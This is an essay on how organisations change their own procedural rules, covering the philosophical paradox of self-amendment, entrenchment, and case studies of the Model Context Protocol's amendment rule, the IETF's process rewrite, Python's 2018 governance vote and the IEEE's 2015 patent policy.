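People who lose an appeal and would gain nothing by leaving can still try to change the procedure they lost under. For example, an engineer who thinks an IETF chair was wrong to declare consensus could propose a stricter definition of consensus. Whether they succeed depends on the organisation's rule for amending its procedures, and the organisation can usually change that rule too.

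In the earlier example, a company's board may amend its safety policy by majority vote thirty days after publishing a draft. The board could use this rule to abolish the wait, by publishing a draft that removes it and approving that draft thirty days later. Boards and legislatures often use a rule to change that same rule, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why the result is valid.

### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

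The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that it can't. The philosopher Peter Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, summarises a book-length reply. One chapter, Suber's *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's argument as a deduction. For a standards body whose members want to lower the threshold for amendments, it would go like this:

1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, two-thirds of the members approve it.
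2. Two-thirds of the members have approved an amendment that replaces "two-thirds" with "more than half".
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid if, and only if, more than half of the members approve it.

A later amendment with 60% support would be invalid under line 1 but valid under line 3, so the conclusion contradicts the rule that was supposed to prove it. A valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict any of them. Ross concluded that no rule can lawfully authorise a replacement that conflicts with it.

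The most common reply is that the two rules apply at different times. Members follow the two-thirds rule until the vote and the new rule afterwards, so nobody has to obey both at once. Ross thought this missed the problem because the new rule gets its authority from the old one, and a premise can't be dropped and still support a conclusion.

Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the written ones. It requires people to obey the existing amendment rule until a successor is adopted under it, then to obey the successor, and so on. Each written rule gets its authority from the unwritten one, so none has to replace itself. But nobody enacted the unwritten rule, and nobody can change it. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that the only reason to believe in it is that Ross's theory needs it.

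H.L.A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with "continuing" power can make any law at any time, except one that permanently limits its own power, while a legislature with "self-embracing" power can impose such a limit and is then bound by it. For example, if a company's board has continuing power over its safety policy, a clause stating that no future board may drop outside testing doesn't bind next year's directors. Suber doesn't think the distinction answers Ross, though, because permission to do something contradictory doesn't make it consistent.

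Suber's preferred answer is that legal change doesn't have to work like a deduction. Following Hart, he argues that law ultimately rests on what officials and the public accept as law. Similarly, two companies can rewrite the clause on how to amend their contract because the contract gets its force from their agreement, not from the clause. Ross's approach also implies, absurdly, that no legal system could ever have started, because every valid rule would need an earlier valid rule. In practice, 47 of the 50 American states had amended the amendment clauses of their constitutions, and no court had struck down any of those changes.

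This is a convincing account of how rules change, but Suber uses acceptance to explain what counts as law, not what is legitimate. People may go along with a new procedure because they haven't noticed it or aren't in a position to object. If companies keep using a safety standard after its committee makes it easier to amend, their use shows that the new rule is in force, but not that the people the standard protects have good reason to accept it.

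### Making some rules harder to change

An organisation entrenches a rule by making it harder to change than its other rules. A standards body might let a simple majority edit most of its procedures but require a three-quarters majority to shorten the public comment period. Complete entrenchment would forbid any change to the comment period.

Entrenchment often has a loophole. Suppose clause 4 guarantees sixty days for comments, and clause 9 requires a three-quarters majority to amend clause 4. Unless clause 9 also applies to itself, a simple majority can repeal it and then repeal clause 4. The drafters could close the loophole by requiring a three-quarters majority to change clause 9 too.

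Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how section 5 of the amendment article in New Mexico's constitution protected section 1, the main amendment procedure, from any change except through a special convention. Section 5 did not protect itself, and in 1970 the state's Attorney General advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal it. Section 5 survived because attempts to repeal it in 1965, 1970 and 1971 failed.

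The same Attorney General had to consider eight amendments that legislators proposed in 1970, although he read the constitution as allowing such proposals only in odd-numbered years. He doubted that a court would overturn them if voters had approved them. A popular vote could apparently make up for a breach of the amendment procedure.

Suber argues that even a clause that forbids its own repeal will eventually give way if people stop accepting it. Companies and standards bodies should therefore be wary of promising that a rule will never change. A more dependable protection is to require the agreement of someone with different interests whom insiders can't replace. Anthropic's board, by contrast, would need no one else's consent to amend the rule that requires its approval.

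### The Model Context Protocol's amendment rule

Until December 2025, the Model Context Protocol had no procedure for amending its governance document. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) warned that this could lead to ad hoc changes without proper community input, and proposed a rule, SEP-2085, that is now in force. Only Lead Maintainers can propose an amendment. They must give their reasons and the exact wording in writing, and allow at least five days for comments. Two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must then approve the amendment in a recorded vote.

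The current Model Context Protocol governance document adds that LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that the project legally belongs to, must also approve.

Soria Parra, a Lead Maintainer, both wrote and sponsored the proposal. When the project adopted its first amendment rule, it had no earlier one that could have authorised it. On Ross's view this is a serious difficulty, but on Suber's it is enough that the maintainers treat the rule as binding.

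SEP-2085 records three alternatives that Soria Parra rejected:

| Alternative | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Elect new Lead Maintainers | An election could be slow and disruptive during a change of leadership |
| Let any maintainer propose amendments | Frequent proposals could make governance unstable |
| Allow a longer comment period, such as 30 days | This would be excessive for a project whose Core Maintainers meet every two weeks |

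Soria Parra justifies the five-day comment period by writing that it allows for at least one meeting cycle, but a cycle lasts fourteen days. A Lead Maintainer could publish an amendment the day after one meeting, and the comment period could end more than a week before the next. The Core Maintainers could then vote in the project's chat. A fourteen-day period would have guaranteed a meeting without a month's delay.

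The argument for letting only Lead Maintainers propose amendments is also weak. The restriction prevents a stream of proposals, but so would requiring three maintainers to support a proposal before it goes to a vote. Under the current rule, even if all six other Core Maintainers agreed that the Lead Maintainers' veto should be removed, they could not propose removing it.

### Counting the votes

The project has two Lead Maintainers, and its governance document lists six other people as Core Maintainers. The number of votes needed for an amendment depends on whether the Lead Maintainers count as Core Maintainers.

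| | Lead Maintainers count | Lead Maintainers don't count |
|---|---|---|
| People in the total | 8 | 6 |
| Votes needed | 6 | 4 |
| Votes needed from the other six if both Lead Maintainers are in favour | 4 | 4 |
| Votes needed from the other six if one Lead Maintainer is against | 5 | 4 |

The Model Context Protocol document describes the Lead Maintainers as "part of the Core Maintainer group", so they probably count towards the total and an amendment needs six votes, though the separate lists of names leave some room for doubt. Whether they count matters only when the Lead Maintainers disagree, because if both are in favour, an amendment needs four of the other six votes either way. The word "all" more clearly means that two-thirds of the whole group must approve, so a Core Maintainer who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes against.

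Three opponents among the six can therefore block an amendment, at least on paper. But the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers. If both Lead Maintainers and three others support an amendment and three oppose it, it fails with five votes out of eight. The Lead Maintainers could then remove one opponent, which would give them five votes out of seven and be enough to pass it, or appoint one new supporter and win with six out of nine. If their own votes didn't count, they would have to remove two opponents or appoint three supporters.

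The governance document sets no waiting period between changing the membership and holding a vote. There is no sign that the Lead Maintainers have ever changed the membership to win a vote, and the public would notice if they did. But the two-thirds requirement mainly protects the project against careless amendments, and much less against two Lead Maintainers who are determined to pass one. It would help to limit voting to people who were Core Maintainers when the proposal appeared.

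The requirement for LF Projects' consent is the only check that the Lead Maintainers can't remove by changing the membership. They can't easily abolish it either, because an amendment to drop it would need LF Projects' consent. The document doesn't give grounds for refusal or a deadline for an answer. LF Projects might treat its approval as a formality.

The text also leaves unclear whether one Lead Maintainer could veto an amendment that the other proposed, even after the Core Maintainers had approved it. An amendment "takes effect" once two-thirds approve it, but it also needs LF Projects' approval. The sensible reading is that it takes effect only after both approvals.

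The scope of the amendment rule is also unclear. The governance document leaves the full definition of each role to a separate text, the Contributor Ladder, which includes the rules for becoming a maintainer. If that text isn't part of "this governance structure", the maintainers can change who gets a vote without following the amendment procedure.

SEP-2085 also covers the departure of Lead Maintainers. If one leaves, any who remain choose the successor. If none remain, the Core Maintainers have 30 days to choose one by majority vote, and until they do, they run the project by two-thirds votes. They couldn't amend the governance document during that time, because nobody could propose an amendment.

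### How the IETF is rewriting its own process

The IETF's amendment rule is much more open. RFC 2026, its 1996 process document, is a Best Current Practice, and the IETF can replace it through the same procedure as any other document of that kind. Anyone can propose new text, join the discussion and appeal. Formally, changing how the IETF approves standards requires no more agreement than publishing a document on good practice for running a network.

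The current rewrite began in August 2024, according to Salz, and a working group called PROCON took it over in July 2025. By then, more than 20 RFCs had updated RFC 2026 and RFC 2418, the rules for working groups. The editors of the new version wanted a "single source of truth", in the words of their IETF slides, and considered it necessary before any further reform.

The group's charter, IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, instructs it to merge the later updates and known corrections into the two documents. The group may consider changing only the procedures for how working groups set milestones and how they adopt drafts. Changing any other procedure in those documents requires a new charter. The group is also writing a separate document on which duties the IETF's chair can delegate and who takes over if the chair can't serve.

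Without a narrow charter, people who had lost old arguments about consensus or appeals would have a reason to start them again, and the IETF might never finish the consolidation. But a narrow charter also leads participants to argue about whether the charter allows each edit instead of whether the edit is a good idea.

Daniel J. Bernstein, who was also fighting the ML-KEM draft, raised such an objection in June 2026. The older rules called for the IETF to resolve disagreements through open review and discussion. The new draft changed this to open review "and, where appropriate, open discussion". Bernstein argued that the added words were not part of any merger and had nothing to do with milestones or adoption, so they violated the charter. Another participant, Eliot Lear, replied that RFC 2026 already permitted this. Bernstein answered that the passage Lear had in mind covered a different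 situation.

This two-word change could let an official decide that a dispute doesn't need open discussion. The draft that Salz and Bradner posted later in June has the older wording. According to its change log, they also removed some changes that were out of scope, as Bernstein had pointed out and the responsible Area Director had confirmed. The charter therefore gave Bernstein, a frequent critic of the leadership, an argument that worked without majority support.

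The limits have since begun to loosen. At a meeting on 23 July, the chairs pointed out that a strict reading would stop the group from correcting even obsolete technical details. They proposed amending the charter, and their first wording would also have let the group incorporate IESG statements. Lars Eggert worried that naming these statements could turn the IESG's temporary interpretations into permanent rules. Participants mostly favoured a simpler addition, that the new documents "shall document current policy accurately". The minutes (IETF, 2026) also record a decision to reverse one of the changes made in response to Bernstein, as the group had concluded that RFC 2026 never required every discussion to be public.

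The same meeting agreed to leave out RFC 2418's sentence about 51% and 99% of a working group. Colin Perkins argued that the figures were wrong, because even a 99% majority can't override a valid, unresolved technical objection. Leaving the sentence out brings the text closer to Pete Resnick's account of rough consensus, and is probably an improvement. But the change doesn't concern milestones or adoption, and it counts as documenting current policy only if the IETF had already accepted Resnick's view.

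The group missed its June 2026 deadline for sending the new RFC 2026 to the IESG. IETF records show version 11, dated 1 July, in the working group's last call. By mid-September, announcements on the IETF mailing list covered a newer draft of the working group rules but no newer version of the main process document. The 1996 rules remain in force, and any approval of the replacement will follow them.

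### One-time exceptions

Sometimes an organisation needs to break a rule once without changing it. RFC 2026 has a variance procedure for this, and Salz and Bradner's new version keeps it. For example, two standards may depend on each other while the rules prevent either from going first. The working group can then recommend an exception, and the IESG can approve it if the likely benefits to the internet community outweigh the drawbacks of ignoring the rule.

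The IESG has to consider whether it could solve the problem without an exception, what precedent an exception would set, and how narrow it can make the exception. It then publishes the proposal as an Internet-Draft, naming the exact rule causing the problem, and gives everyone at least four weeks to comment. The IESG publishes an approved exception permanently as a Best Current Practice, and anyone can appeal.

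An exception made under the variance procedure can't shorten a required waiting period or remove the need for openness, fairness, consensus and proper records. It also can't change the IESG's review, the appeals process or the procedure itself. The IESG therefore couldn't use an exception to skip a last call on an urgent AI standard, whereas CEN and CENELEC's October 2025 decision let them skip a formal vote.

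This is a limited form of entrenchment. The IETF can still permanently change any of the protected rules, but only through the normal process and with a general rule that applies to everyone's documents. That makes it harder to relax a safeguard for one favoured proposal. The main drawback is that four weeks of comments plus a recommendation and a review would be too slow for an emergency.

### Python chooses a government

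Python had no rule for changing how it was led when its creator, Guido van Rossum, resigned in July 2018. As "Benevolent Dictator for Life", he had the final say on every change to the language. He resigned after a bitter argument over a proposal to let programmers assign a value in the middle of an expression. He did not name a successor, and left the core developers, who maintain the language's main software, to work out how to govern themselves.

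The core developers first had to agree on how to decide. They collected seven proposals, which ranged from a new single leader to a council of outsiders, and planned to vote by instant runoff, in which the option with the fewest first choices drops out at each stage. Some developers objected because a compromise that everyone ranked second could lose in the first round. The group then switched to a Condorcet method, which selects the option, if there is one, that would beat each of the others in a two-way contest.

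The vote, held in December 2018, offered the seven models and an eighth option of further discussion. Of 94 eligible core developers, 62 voted. The model with a five-person elected Steering Council beat every other option. The core developers elected the first council, which included van Rossum, in early 2019. Python's millions of users could follow the debate but had no vote.

The only authority for calling this vote was that the core developers went along with it. It worked partly because van Rossum supported a handover and partly because the losing side could see that the winner had beaten its preferred model head to head. The "further discussion" option also helped, because voters who chose a model over it were in effect agreeing that the model was good enough to settle the matter.

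The core developers can amend the new constitution with two-thirds of the votes cast, but the Steering Council can't amend it alone. Counting only the votes cast makes a large difference in a volunteer project. In 2018, 62 of the 94 people eligible voted, and at that turnout an amendment would have needed 42 votes. The Model Context Protocol's rule requires two-thirds of everyone eligible, which would have been 63 votes, so even a unanimous vote would have failed. That rule suits a committee of eight much better than a large group in which many members are no longer active.

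Python also allows no more than two council members to work for the same employer. The Model Context Protocol has no such limit, and its Core Maintainers choose its leaders only if both Lead Maintainers are gone.

### The IEEE's patent policy

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which develops the standards behind Wi-Fi, had clear rules for changing its policies and followed a formal process when it made a change in 2015. The change still divided its participants for years.

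Companies often own patents on technology that a standard requires. The IEEE asks them for a written assurance that they will license those patents on reasonable terms, so that other companies can build Wi-Fi devices. The 2015 policy explained what "reasonable" meant. It recommended basing royalties on the value of the smallest component that uses the invention, such as a chip, instead of the price of a whole phone. It also sharply limited when a patent owner who had given an assurance could ask a court to block sales of a product.

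A committee on patents drafted the policy and published versions for comment. The standards association's governing bodies approved it, and the IEEE's Board of Directors gave final approval in February 2015. The engineers who write the standards in working groups had no vote on the policy in that role. The US Department of Justice had reviewed the policy and said it did not intend to challenge it.

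The opponents included Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital, which earn large sums from licensing. They argued that the policy would reduce the value of their inventions and that companies that mostly pay royalties had too much influence over the drafting. Companies that make devices and chips, including Apple, Cisco and Intel, generally supported the policy. Both sides had money at stake, so neither side's opinion is strong evidence of whether the policy was fair.

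The opponents lost the vote but didn't have to accept the terms, because the IEEE can only request assurances. Several refused to give them under the new policy, and some offered to license on the old terms instead. Work on Wi-Fi continued, and the IEEE finished the standard for Wi-Fi 6 in 2021. But a company building a device could be less sure which licensing terms applied to it, although the policy was meant to clarify those terms.

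In 2020, under a different administration, the Justice Department told the IEEE that people had misread its earlier letter as an endorsement, and encouraged the IEEE to reconsider the policy. In September 2022 the IEEE announced a revision that took effect at the start of 2023. The revision made the disputed ways of calculating royalties optional and gave patent owners more freedom to seek court orders against companies that wouldn't negotiate in good faith.

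The IEEE may have revised its 2015 policy only because patent owners could withhold something it needed, so the revision doesn't prove that the policy was wrong. The people an AI safety standard protects can rarely apply that kind of pressure.
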